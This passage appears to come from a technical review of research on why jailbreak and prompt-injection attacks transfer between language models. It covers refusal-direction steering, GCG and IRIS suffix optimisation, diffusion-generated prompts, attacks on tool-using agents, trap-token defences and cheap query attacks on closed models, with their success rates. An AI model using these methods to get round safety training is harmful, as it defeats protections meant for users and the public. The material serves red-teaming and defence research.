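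Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more similar. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other, using only the other's replies to harmless requests. The two became more alike, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator transferred better to the original, as did new white-box attacks built on the imitator. Anyone with access to a closed model can collect its replies to harmless requests.

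This supports the explanation based on imitation but doesn't show what the models share. The similarity score comes from harmless prompts, so it doesn't measure refusal. The transfer score reflects how prompts rank, not how often they succeed, so a model that resists almost every prompt would still score high if the few that succeeded were the strongest ones on the surrogate.

### A direction for refusal

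The most specific proposal about what the models share comes from work that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. They recorded a model's activations at the last token of many harmful and harmless prompts, at one layer, and took the difference between the two averages:

v = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

This v is the refusal direction. Subtracting it from the activations made models refuse harmful requests less often, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. If refusal depends on such a direction in most aligned models, a suffix that moves the activations against it in one model might do the same in another.

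Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, examined whether this accounts for the suffixes that transfer. Write a for the activation on a plain request and a′ for the activation on the same request with a suffix. Their three measures are:

- Refusal connectivity, a · v: how strongly the plain request points in the refusal direction.
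- Suffix push, a · v − a′ · v: how much the suffix reduces that.
- Orthogonal shift: the length of the part of a′ − a that lies at right angles to v.

Suppose activations had only two numbers and v was (2, 0). A request for a pancake recipe has the activation (3, 2), so its refusal connectivity is 6. A suffix moves the activation to (1.5, 4). The product with v falls from 6 to 3, so the suffix push is 3. The second number rises from 2 to 4, so the orthogonal shift is 2.

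Ball and colleagues ran GCG on four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they ran it 100 times, with different random seeds, on each of 100 harmful requests, which produced 10,000 suffixes. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it had not been built for, making 990,000 combinations per model. They used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to classify the replies, and its labels matched those of human raters 98.65% of the time in a check.

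They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each measure changes the odds of success. The table converts their coefficients into the factor by which the odds change when a measure rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay at their averages.

| Model | Suffix push | Refusal connectivity | Orthogonal shift | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | × 21 | × 0.28 | × 1.3 | 69% |
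| Vicuna-13B | × 32 | × 0.008 | × 0.46 | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B | × 37 | × 0.25 | × 0.76 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | × 2.9 | no clear effect | × 1.7 | 19% |

Suffix push raises the odds of success in all four models. It is the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna, where the request's refusal connectivity is a stronger one. Orthogonal shift predicts success in every model when it is the only measure in the regression, but when suffix push is added, its effect is small, and positive in some models and negative in others.

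Whether a suffix built for one request also works on another depends very little on how similar the two requests are in meaning. That similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variance in transfer success in any model, and less than 1% in Vicuna and Llama 3.2. This fits the idea that a successful suffix acts on refusal in general rather than on one topic.

The results above concern transfer between requests within one model. Ball and colleagues also tested transfer between models, using Qwen and the more strongly aligned Llama 3.2. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes built on Qwen did on Llama 3.2. A shared mechanism would explain this asymmetry, since a suffix that pushes hard enough to overcome strong refusal should easily overcome weak refusal. Suffix push again predicted success from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. In the other direction, too few suffixes worked for the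 regression to show a relationship.

### Attacks aimed at refusal itself

If strings transfer because they suppress refusal, optimizing them directly to suppress refusal should make them transfer better. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this with an attack called IRIS in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*.

Huang and colleagues first built one GCG suffix for each of 50 requests and tried every suffix on all 50. On Llama 2, 34% of the suffixes worked on their own request, but the best single suffix worked on 88% of the requests. On Llama 3 the figures were 2% and 18%. This is surprising because a suffix that only forced one particular reply should not do better on other requests than the suffixes made for them. They concluded that the best suffixes turn off refusal in general. They also found that results varied a lot between random seeds, so part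 of the gap comes from picking the luckiest of 50 searches.

IRIS adds a term to the loss that penalises activations along the refusal direction. Huang and colleagues combined it with two existing searches, GCG and AutoDAN, which starts from a hand-written prompt. They built all the suffixes on Llama-3-8B, chose the one that worked best on the first 50 requests, and sent it once to each closed model with each of 50 new requests. They used another language model, Llama Guard 2, to judge the replies.

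| Search | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| GCG with IRIS | 86% | 30% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% |
| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90% | 52% | 76% |

This is better evidence than a correlation, because Huang and colleagues targeted the refusal direction of one small open model and the strings then worked more often on closed models from another company. The success rate on GPT-4o rose by 20 points with both searches. On o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, it rose from 28% to 66% with AutoDAN. The 76% on GPT-4o comes from the version of IRIS that starts from a hand-written prompt, and that method reached 56% without IRIS. The optimised token string alone reached 22%. IRIS also replaces the usual target text with a reply the surrogate gives when its refusal direction is suppressed, so the penalty may not account for the whole gain,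 although Huang and colleagues found that the older target was only slightly weaker on Llama 3.

The paper's best-known comparison needs similar care. Against a version of Llama 3 protected by Circuit Breakers, a defence that retrains the model's activations, IRIS succeeded on 25% of requests and white-box GCG on 2.5%. The 25% again comes from the version of IRIS with a hand-written start, and Huang and colleagues copied the 2.5% from the paper that introduced the defence. The surrogate was the ordinary Llama 3, from which the protected model derives. A string from a closely related model therefore beat a direct attack with full access, which is good evidence that the direct attack is weak but little evidence about transfer between unrelated models.

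### Newer claims of transfer to closed models

Since late 2025, researchers have reported high transfer rates with three other approaches.

The first still searches token by token. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, January 2026) introduced RAILS, a random search that needs only the surrogates' scores. On Llama 2, its basic version did about as well as GCG (42% against 45%). Because RAILS uses no gradients, it can combine surrogates with different vocabularies, which Zou and colleagues' method can't easily do. The suffixes reached success rates of 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo, with up to 20 tries per request and a trained classifier as judge.

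If models share a weakness, suffixes built on several different surrogates should transfer better than suffixes built on one, and on Gemini they did. Suffixes built on single models reached between 4.9% and 31.7%, while those built on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen together reached 51.2%. The GPT-4 Turbo results are less clear. The same combination reached only 12.2%, no better than some single surrogates, and the 22.0% comes from a set with Llama 3 in place of Llama 2. All of RAILS's transfer rates are multiples of 1/41, which implies a test on 41 requests, so the two GPT-4 Turbo results differ by four requests. Both GPT targets date from November 2023, so they were also old by 2026.

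The second approach searches for readable text that makes a model give any reply with the harmful meaning, rather than one with an exact opening. Lian, Pan and colleagues tested it on newer models in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (May 2026), following the protocol of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests with its own judge. On GPT-4.1 it succeeded on 46.7% of requests, but 16.3% succeeded with no attack, and the older methods TAP and PAIR reached 43.3% and 41.0%. On GPT-5 it reached 18.7%, while the plain request, TAP, PAIR and transferred GCG suffixes all scored zero.

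A separate filter may have caused some of the GPT-5 failures. Lian and colleagues sent their prompts through Microsoft's Azure service, which blocked many of them. They believe the model had often begun to comply, but they received a notice that the prompt had triggered the filter, which doesn't show what the model would have written.

The third approach uses diffusion language models, which fill in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Such a model can start from a reply and fill in a prompt that would plausibly precede it. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (first posted in November 2025) describes an attack that samples many such prompts without using the target model. On GPT-5, set to its minimum amount of reasoning, at least one of 100 prompts worked for 53% of requests. Transferred GCG suffixes reached 4% with the same number of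 tries, and random changes to spelling and capitals reached 13%. A model trained to give StrongREJECT scores judged the replies, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) reports the same advantage over GCG on five open models.

The explanation offered for this transfer is that language models all approximate the same body of human text, so they largely agree on which prompts lead to which replies. This explanation doesn't involve a refusal direction. If it is right, a sampled prompt should be more likely to work when both the sampling model and the target closely approximate that text. Consistent with this, diffusion models trained on more text produced more successful prompts, but the comparison covers only three models, which also differ in training method. The 53% also depends heavily on the 100 tries. If every request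 were equally hard and the tries were independent, a single prompt would work only about 0.75% of the time.

Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues combine the two explanations in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (August 2026). They generated prompts with a diffusion model steered away from its "safety neurons", the small share of its internal units that respond most to harmful requests. With five tries per request and the model Qwen3Guard as judge, the prompts succeeded on 71.4% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, 69.9% to GPT-5.4 Nano and 52.4% to Claude 4.5 Haiku. On a second set of 100 requests, the rates were 68%, 57% and 32%.

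These are the smaller, cheaper models in their families, and the prompts place the request inside a role-play and reword it in milder terms rather than using adversarial suffixes. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, diffusion alone succeeded on 23% of 100 requests, adding milder wording raised this to 53%, and adding steering raised it to 84%. Steering used only the surrogate's internals, so the 31-point gain from it is some of the best evidence that an open model's refusal mechanism resembles a closed model's.

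The next table sets the newer attacks beside transferred GCG suffixes where the researchers report both.

| Attack | Closed target | Success | GCG transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAILS | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.9% | 53.5% |
| RAILS | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.2% | 12.5% |
| RAILS | GPT-4 Turbo | 22.0% | 19.5% |
| Semantic attack | GPT-4.1 | 46.7% | 31.3% |
| Semantic attack | GPT-5 | 18.7% | 0% |
| Diffusion prompts | GPT-5, minimum reasoning | 53% | 4% |

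The rows can't be compared directly because the requests, judges and numbers of tries differ. Even within the RAILS rows, two of the GCG figures can't come from the same 41 requests. But on GPT-5, readable prompts transfer some of the time, while GCG's strings almost never do.

### From small open models to frontier models

Ball and colleagues studied models with at most 13 billion parameters, and their measures require the target's activations, so only the owner of a closed model can compute them. Outsiders can see whether the model complied, but not why. The string may have moved the model's activations against a refusal direction or imitated a kind of text that the model usually goes along with, or the model might have answered the request without it.

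Even within the open models, the correlation is weaker evidence than the odds in the table suggest. The researchers read the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the reply begins. At that point, the activations of a model that is about to comply will probably look less like those of a model that is about to refuse, whatever made it comply. Suffix push may therefore partly measure the success it is supposed to predict.

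Ball and colleagues also tried interventions, but the effects were small. When they changed GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 to reward suffix push, the share of successful combinations rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but it fell to about 1% at the two highest. When they reworded requests to point less in the refusal direction, success rose slightly, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. IRIS had much larger effects, so the refusal direction seems to matter, but the regression alone doesn't establish how much.

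The results also give some reason to doubt that the pattern extends to better-defended models. The three measures explained 50% to 69% of the variance in the older or more easily attacked models, but only 19% in Llama 3.2, on which suffixes transferred least. This is limited evidence, because it comes from one model, which was also the smallest of the four. But frontier models are presumably closer to Llama 3.2 than to Vicuna in how thoroughly their developers trained them to refuse.

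Common ancestry may explain part of what looks like a universal weakness. Dumitrescu and colleagues compared safety neurons in Qwen-2.5-7B with those in two diffusion models that other developers had built from Qwen's weights. Between 31% and 42% were the same. Disabling the neurons identified in Qwen raised the success rate of harmful requests on one of these descendants from 7.0% to 86.3%. Two models with no link to Qwen shared none of its safety neurons. This is weak evidence that they lack the same mechanism, because a neuron's position has no common meaning in models with separate origins, and the mechanism could be in different places. But the surrogate was also related to its target in the Circuit Breakers result for IRIS, by descent, and in the GPT-3.5 result of 2023, by imitation.

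When Lian and colleagues extended the prompts in their semantic attack one token at a time, 1.7% worked on GPT-5, compared with 18.7% when they added up to four tokens at once. They take this as a sign that coherent phrases transfer and that unreadable strings are specific to the model they came from.

Zou and colleagues had seen hints of this in 2023. As they optimized a suffix on the four Vicuna and Guanaco models, it worked better on closed models at first and then worse, even though the loss on the surrogates kept falling. Nurlanov and colleagues found that suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the surrogate, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better. In both cases, the longer search or longer suffix seems to have exploited features peculiar to the surrogates as well as whatever the models have in common.

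A developer with access to a closed model's activations could test directly whether it shares a surrogate's weakness. The developer would send the closed model strings that strongly suppress refusal in the surrogate, then measure the suffix push (how far each string moves the activations away from the refusal direction) in both models. If the strings that fail on the closed model have a large push in the surrogate but almost none in the closed model, the two models do not share the weakness those strings exploit. If the push is large in both and the closed model still refuses, it has some further protection that the refusal direction does not capture.

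## The view that optimised strings fit only the model they were built on

A search like GCG computes its loss only on the surrogate model, so it doesn't select for strings that work on other models. One view is that most of the strings it finds exploit peculiarities of the surrogate's weights rather than a weakness that models share. If so, the strings would succeed often on the surrogate but transfer poorly, and searching harder on the surrogate would not help an attacker reach a closed model.

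### Data-specific and model-specific prompts

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* states this view formally. Let q(x, y) be the probability that human-written text contains the prompt x followed by the reply y. For each prompt, add up this probability over all harmful replies (leaving out a constant factor):

H(x) = Σ q(x, y), over harmful replies y

Each model m has its own version of H(x), written H_m(x), which uses the model's probabilities instead. A prompt is data-specific if H(x) is high. Models learn from largely the same text, so their values of H_m(x) should all be close to H(x), and the prompt should work on most of them. A prompt is model-specific if H(x) is low but H_m(x) is higher for one model. The value should be low on a second model.

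The sum depends on how common the prompt is and how often a harmful reply follows it. Suppose two models refuse to give pancake recipes, but the question "What did people put in pancakes in the 1950s?" gets a recipe from the first model 60% of the time and from the second 50%. A suffix built on the first model works 90% of the time on that model and 1% on the second. If both models assign a given prompt the same probability, H is 1.2 times as large for the first model as for the second with the question, and 90 times as large with the suffix. The paper's examples of data-specific weaknesses, which are requests put into the past tense or translated into a rarely used language, closely resemble the question.

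The definitions leave a gap because a string can be very rare in human text and still work on many models if their developers trained them to refuse in similar ways, as the refusal-direction account predicts. Nobody can compute q, so researchers call a string model-specific when it fails to transfer, which means the label can't explain the failure.

As evidence, the paper compares three attacks built on Llama-3-8B: GCG, prompts sampled from a diffusion model, and Best-of-N. Best-of-N tries about 1,000 random variations of a request, with changes such as scrambled words and odd capitals, and counts a success if any of them works. The paper tested the attacks on Gemma, Qwen and Zephyr models and on two versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had retrained to resist attacks. The diffusion prompts transferred much better than the other two attacks.

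On Llama 3, Best-of-N succeeded on 99% of requests, the diffusion prompts on 98% and GCG on 39%. A stronger attack on Llama 3 therefore can't explain the diffusion prompts' lead over Best-of-N on other models, but variety could. The diffusion prompts resembled one another less than the other attacks' prompts did, and when one success in about 1,000 tries is enough, a varied set is more likely to contain a prompt that works on a new model. Best-of-N is also an awkward example of a model-specific attack, because its changes are random and use nothing from the model. The paper calls it model-specific in one place and "modelunspecific" in another.

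### Within a family and beyond it

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024) challenged the optimism that followed the first transfer results. Triggers are optimised strings of the kind GCG produces. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) later published the work under a more cautious title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. They found that triggers transferred poorly and inconsistently across 13 open models. Strings built on either the 7-billion-parameter or the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not reliably work on the other.

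They found that models trained to refuse using comparisons between better and worse replies, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, were very robust to transferred strings. Models trained only to copy examples of good replies were especially vulnerable, even when they refused plain harmful requests. Vicuna was trained the second way, so successful transfer to Vicuna is weak evidence about models with more thorough training.

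*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, June 2026) shows most clearly how transfer declines as the target model becomes less like the one the attack was built on. The study tested prompt injection against agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a bank account. It used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces, banks, travel services and chat systems. An attack counted as successful only if a program found that the agent had done what the attacker wanted, such as sending a certain email, so the results don't depend on a judge's reading of the reply.

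Each injection contained the attacker's instruction in plain words, with 15 optimised tokens before it and 15 after it. Hofer and colleagues ran GCG for 800 steps on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, testing 256 candidates per step. They built some strings for a single combination of user task and attacker's goal, and others for 18 combinations at once. Over all 80 combinations in the test, the single-combination strings succeeded on Qwen3-4B 23.0% of the time, and the 18-combination strings 24.1%.

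The transfer test used 20 combinations and only those strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B at least once. These strings were sent unchanged to seven other models.

| Target | Strings built for one combination | Strings built for many |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
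| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The strings kept roughly a third to three quarters of their success within the Qwen family and lost nearly all of it outside. Size can't be the main reason for the loss, because the strings still partly worked on the largest Qwen model, which has almost 60 times as many parameters as the source. The strings built for many combinations did worse on the source but better on every other Qwen model and on Gemini. This is consistent with the idea that a search with a broader goal has less room to exploit accidental features of the source.

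The result within the Qwen3 family differs from the one for Llama 2. Small models are often trained partly on the replies of large ones. If the small Qwen3 models were, the family would have more in common than two sizes of Llama 2 do. Some of the attacks that worked within the family might also have succeeded without the optimised tokens. On Qwen3-4B, the attacker's instruction alone worked about 25% of the time in the chat system and 20% in the bank, though almost never in the other two settings.

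The low rate on GPT-5 should be compared with the rate for attacks run directly against it. When Hofer and colleagues ran TAP directly against GPT-5, with GPT-5 as the attacker model, it succeeded at most 4.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% on Qwen3-4B. GPT-5 often stopped to ask a clarifying question, and the attack then failed. The fall from 61.3% to 1% for transferred strings therefore overstates how much they lose in transfer. The study has no such direct results for Claude or Gemini.

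Unreadable tokens can't be the only reason that attacks fail to transfer, because readable injections also worked differently on different models. Text written as an urgent order from an administrator often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt, but GPT-5 usually ignored it. The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like an ordinary part of the user's task, such as payment details in a bill. Hofer and colleagues also cite a public competition in which 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model failed on every closed model.

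Choosing candidates by their loss on one model may be enough to make the resulting strings specific to that model, even without gradients. In the workplace and chat settings, replacing GCG's gradient with random proposals did not lower its success on Qwen3-4B (about 33%, against 25% with the gradient). Both versions choose among candidates by their loss on Qwen3-4B. The conclusion depends on whether the random version's strings are as specific to Qwen3-4B as the gradient version's, which nobody tested.

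### Copies of the same model

Fine-tuned copies are a stricter test because they start from the same weights as the source model. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) modified a copy of a model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and found that strings built on the original stopped working altogether on the copy.

LoRA leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, the new matrix is

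W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. Only B and A change during training. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 8, the value Du and colleagues used, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

Their correction was a defence against the very strings they went on to test. They chose 100 trap tokens that are rare in ordinary text and trained the model with four aims:

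1. A suffix containing a trap token should have a lower attack loss than a random suffix, so that a search settles on it.
2. The loss of such a suffix should nevertheless stay high enough that the model does not give a harmful reply.
3. The gradient should favour trap tokens, so that a gradient-guided search moves towards them.
4. The model should answer such suffixes with harmless text that contains no refusal, so that an attacker who only checks for refusal phrases stops too early.

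Another term preserves the model's ordinary abilities. If a string does cause a harmful reply, the model's owner can look for trap tokens in it, which would serve as a fingerprint.

Du and colleagues tried this on Qwen, Llama 3 and Vicuna models. Strings from an attack designed to transfer well worked on 89%, 38% and 81% of requests to the original models, but none worked on the LoRA-tuned copies. Yet the strings built on the original Llama 3 succeeded on 20% of requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash, 14% to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11% to GPT-4.1 Mini. They did better on unrelated closed models than on a copy that shares almost all of Llama 3's weights, so shared weights do not guarantee transfer.

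We can infer little about ordinary fine-tuning from this result, because the training taught the copies how to respond to strange suffixes. The training and test requests also came from the same set of 100 harmful requests. In addition, Du and colleagues count a harmful reply as a failed attack if the string contains a trap token. When they ran the same attack directly on the defended copies, 91 attempts produced harmful replies, and all 91 counted as failures under this rule. Strings built on the original models were not traceable in this way, so the zero successes in that direction probably do mean that those strings stopped working.

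Ordinary fine-tuning has a much weaker effect. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of eight open models on five harmless datasets covering general instructions, programming and school mathematics. They ran GCG on the original models and tested the resulting strings on the fine-tuned ones. Strings optimised on the model that a fine-tuned version came from worked better than strings from unrelated models.

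On average, the share of requests that succeeded on both the source and the fine-tuned model ranged from 9.4% for Llama-2-13B to 39.6% for Baichuan2-7B. Running GCG directly on the fine-tuned models succeeded on 29.6% to 70.2% of requests. Transferred strings were therefore about a third to just over half as successful as a direct attack, depending on the model. Fine-tuning on programming exercises isn't meant to change how a model refuses, so even small, unrelated changes to the weights seem to break many optimised strings.

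Tan, Wen and colleagues also built a simple classifier that predicted, from the original Llama 2's activations alone, whether a string would work on a fine-tuned copy that the classifier had not seen. It was about 75% accurate. When they steered a search towards the kind of string that transfers, average transfer rose to between 62.6% and 89.0%. The search was genetic and could start from hand-written text, so the steering may explain only part of the rise. Still, it looks as if a single model is vulnerable both to strings specific to it and to more general ones, and that standard GCG doesn't distinguish between them.

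### Moving the string, or making it readable

If an optimised string fits one model closely, it might also depend on its position in the prompt. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) used GCG to build strings on five open models, some to follow the request and some to precede it. They then tested each string in both positions, using 100 requests and GPT-4 as the judge.

Neither prefixes nor suffixes worked better overall. When strings were tested on the model they were built on, those built as prefixes worked more often on Qwen (60% against 45%), while those built as suffixes worked more often on Mistral (94% against 71%). Moving the string made the largest difference when the target was Vicuna, as the next table shows.

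| Strings built on | Suffix, left at the end | Same suffix, success in either place | Prefix, left at the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 25% | 61% | 53% |
| Qwen | 15% | 52% | 48% |
| Mistral | 19% | 63% | 52% |
| Llama 2 | 24% | 73% | 54% |

A second try alone does not explain these gains. The success rate for suffixes from Llama 2 rose from 24% to 73%, so at least 49% of requests must have succeeded with the string at the front. The strings therefore worked on Vicuna about twice as often in a position they were not designed for. The pattern is much the same for all four sources, which suggests that it comes from Vicuna and that almost any odd text before a request weakens its refusals. Eddoubi and colleagues did not test this with random strings of the same length.

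For the other targets, trying the second position never added more than 15 percentage points to transfer between different models. Even with both positions, strings from other models succeeded on at most 5% of requests to Qwen and 1% to Llama 2. A developer who tests only suffixes can therefore badly underestimate transfer to a weakly trained model, but position does not explain why strings fail on the stronger ones.

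Readability matters more on some targets than on others. Chao and colleagues sent prompts that had worked on Vicuna to six other models and also ran PAIR directly on each of those models.

| Target | PAIR, from Vicuna | GCG, from Vicuna | PAIR, directly on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 57% | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 4% | 48% |
| Gemini Pro | 25% | 4% | 73% |
| Llama 2 | 1% | 0% | 4% |
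| Claude 1 | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PAIR's lead on GPT-4 and Gemini fits the idea that readable prompts rely more on what models have in common. The first two columns count only prompts that had worked on Vicuna, which leaves about 88 requests for PAIR and 56 for GCG. GCG's 56 were probably the easier requests, which would bias the comparison in its favour. Out of all 100 requests, PAIR's prompts from Vicuna worked on GPT-4 for about 24, and GCG's for about 2.

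The exception is GPT-3.5, where the unreadable strings did slightly better than the readable prompts. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 therefore seem to share a weakness, but probably only because Vicuna partly imitates GPT-3.5. On Llama 2 and the Claude models, the readable prompts failed too, and attacking those models directly with PAIR did hardly better, so we can't tell from these rows whether a prompt is model-specific.

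### Why the transfer results conflict

The studies behind the two views differ in nearly every respect, as four of their results show.

| Attack | Surrogate | Strings sent per request | How success was judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG with IRIS (Huang and colleagues) | Llama 3 | One, the best of 50 in an earlier test | Language model | 22% on GPT-4o |
| RAILS (Nurlanov and colleagues) | Three open models | Up to 20 | Trained classifier | 22% on GPT-4 Turbo |
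| GCG (Chao and colleagues) | Vicuna | One that had worked on Vicuna | Language model | 4% on GPT-4 |
| GCG (Hofer and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | Several, with the results averaged | Check of the agent's actions | Under 2% on GPT-5 |

The number of attempts could explain much of the disagreement about GPT-4. The GPT-4 versions in the second and third rows are no more than about two months apart. If each try had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of 20 tries would succeed 56% of the time. Real tries are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a 22% success rate with 20 tries is consistent with 4% with one.

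Choosing the best string has a similar effect. In an earlier version of *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang and colleagues called GCG's suffixes "inherently universal and transferable", but their evidence concerned the best suffix. Meade and colleagues asked whether suffixes transfer consistently. Both can be right if a few strings in each batch transfer well and most don't. The classifier could partly predict which strings would still work on fine-tuned copies, which suggests such a mixture.

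The choice of surrogate made a large difference in the tests by Du and colleagues. With the same search and judge, strings from Llama 3 succeeded on the three closed models 15% of the time on average, and strings from Vicuna 2%. Chao and colleagues used Vicuna and Huang and colleagues used Llama 3, so the surrogate alone might account for a several-fold difference between their results. This fits the earlier finding by Ball and colleagues that strings from a strongly aligned model work on a weaker one.

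The objective is harder to assess. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, blame poor transfer on the token-forcing loss, which insists on one exact opening even though a model might naturally begin a harmful reply in some other way. They made two changes: the prompt now tells the model in plain words how to begin, and the loss covers only the first few tokens of the target. With Llama-3-8B as the surrogate, average success on seven other models rose from 18.4% to 50.3%. (Du and colleagues used this attack in their transfer tests.)

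However, success on Llama 3 itself also rose, from 31.5% to 85.2%. Transfer was about 58% of the source rate before the changes and 59% after them, so the attack became stronger but no less specific. With Llama 2 as the surrogate, the ratio improved from 40% to 64%. Nearly all the gain came from the plain instruction, which may transfer because it is readable text. Changing the loss alone slightly lowered the average. On GPT-4, the full method raised success from 5.8% to only 13.5%. The gain from IRIS on GPT-4o, with the surrogate unchanged, is better evidence that the objective matters.

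Judges can't explain the lowest results, because Hofer and colleagues checked what the agents did. But their study is limited as evidence against a shared refusal mechanism, because the injected instructions were often harmless in themselves, such as sending an email. A model that obeys one may never have been inclined to refuse it. For the attack to work, the model only has to treat the instruction as if it came from the user. Strings that exploit this could be specific to one model family even if refusal works in much the same way in all of them.

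The effect of the target's age is the hardest to separate from the other differences, because no study sent strings from the same batch to closed models from both 2023 and 2026. Newer models may resist transferred strings because they have less in common with the surrogates, or because they resist all attacks better.

A controlled experiment would use open models in the place of closed ones, so that the researchers could also attack each target directly. They would build all strings on one surrogate and send them to a copy with ordinary fine-tuning, to an unrelated model trained to imitate the surrogate, and to an unrelated model with refusal training of its own. Each string would get one try, and humans would check a sample of the judge's decisions. The useful measure is then

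relative transfer = (T − R) / (D − R)

where T is the success rate of the transferred strings, R that of random strings of the same length, and D that of strings built on the target itself with the same search and budget. If T is 12%, R is 2% and D is 42%, relative transfer is 25%. The measure corrects both for targets like Vicuna, on which almost any string may work, and for targets like GPT-5, on which almost nothing does.

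The researchers would run the test twice, once with the standard token-forcing loss and once with an added term that suppresses refusal. If models share a weakness in how they refuse, the strings from the second run should have high relative transfer even to the unrelated model. If optimised strings fit only their own model, relative transfer to the unrelated model should be near zero with either loss, and only the copy and perhaps the imitator should remain vulnerable. Repeating the test with the best string from each batch, and then with 20 tries per request, would show how much of the published disagreement comes from selecting the best strings and from making repeated tries.

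## The view that hiding the weights only raises the attacker's cost

The low transfer rates on closed models apply only to strings built on other models. An attacker can also search against the closed model itself, using whatever its interface returns to decide which changes to keep. On this view, hiding the weights makes the search slower, more expensive and easier to notice, but doesn't prevent it.

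Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, compared transfer and query attacks. They tried to make Vicuna-7B output exact harmful strings, using Vicuna-13B as the surrogate. Prompts built on the surrogate and sent unchanged never worked. When the search could also test candidates on the target, it succeeded for 38.8% of the strings, and when it used the target's own gradients, it succeeded for 79.1%. A transfer rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist a query attack.

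### What each answer tells a search

GCG uses gradients to get a rough estimate of how each possible token swap would change the probability of the target text. It gets these estimates for all swaps at once and uses them to choose which candidates to test. Testing a candidate requires only the probability of the target text, so an attacker who can see token probabilities can still do it without the weights, but each query tests only one candidate.

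Seeing that probability saves an attacker many queries. Suppose a change to the suffix raises the probability that the reply begins with "Sure" from 1% to 2%. An attacker who sees probabilities can detect this by querying each version once, but one who sees only text gets an apology nearly every time from both, and would need about 1,800 replies to each version to tell them apart reliably. If the model always gives its most likely reply, the two versions look identical however often the attacker asks.

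*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) showed how much an attacker could do with token probabilities at that time. Its random search changed a few neighbouring tokens of a 25-token suffix and kept the change if "Sure" became more likely as the first word of the reply. The suffix followed a hand-written template, and the search often started from a suffix that had worked on an easier request. The table gives the results on 50 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

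| Model | Template alone | Template and search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |

The search accounted for all of the attack's success on Llama 2 and most of it on GPT-4 Turbo. On GPT-4o the template mattered more. The standard template never worked, and adding the search hardly helped, so Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a new template for that model. They also had to deal with noise from GPT-4 Turbo, which returned different probabilities for the same query.

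Claude's interface returned no probabilities, so the attackers couldn't run the search on it. Prompts developed on GPT-4 worked for every request to Claude 3 Sonnet but for none to Claude 3 Opus. However, the interface let users write the opening words of Claude's reply. Using that feature with the template, and no search, the attackers reached a 100% success rate on every Claude model they tried, although the judge wrongly counted some replies from Claude 2.1 as successes. Withholding probabilities does little good if another feature of the interface gives the attacker the same control.

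Queries to a closed model cost money, and an attacker can use a surrogate model to send fewer of them. Hayase and colleagues attacked a text-completion version of GPT-3.5. At each step, they scored 8,192 candidates on Mistral 7B, a small open model, and sent only the 32 best to GPT-3.5. Mistral 7B had no refusal training, so it was useless for a pure transfer attack, but it could still rank candidates roughly. The attack produced 79.6% of 574 exact harmful strings for at most 10 cents each and 86.0% for at most 20 cents each, and the whole experiment cost $80.

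Part of this success came from the starting prompt. Hayase and colleagues began with a prompt that repeated the target string, and for 28% of the strings that was enough without any search. When they started from random tokens instead, they succeeded on only two of 20 strings.

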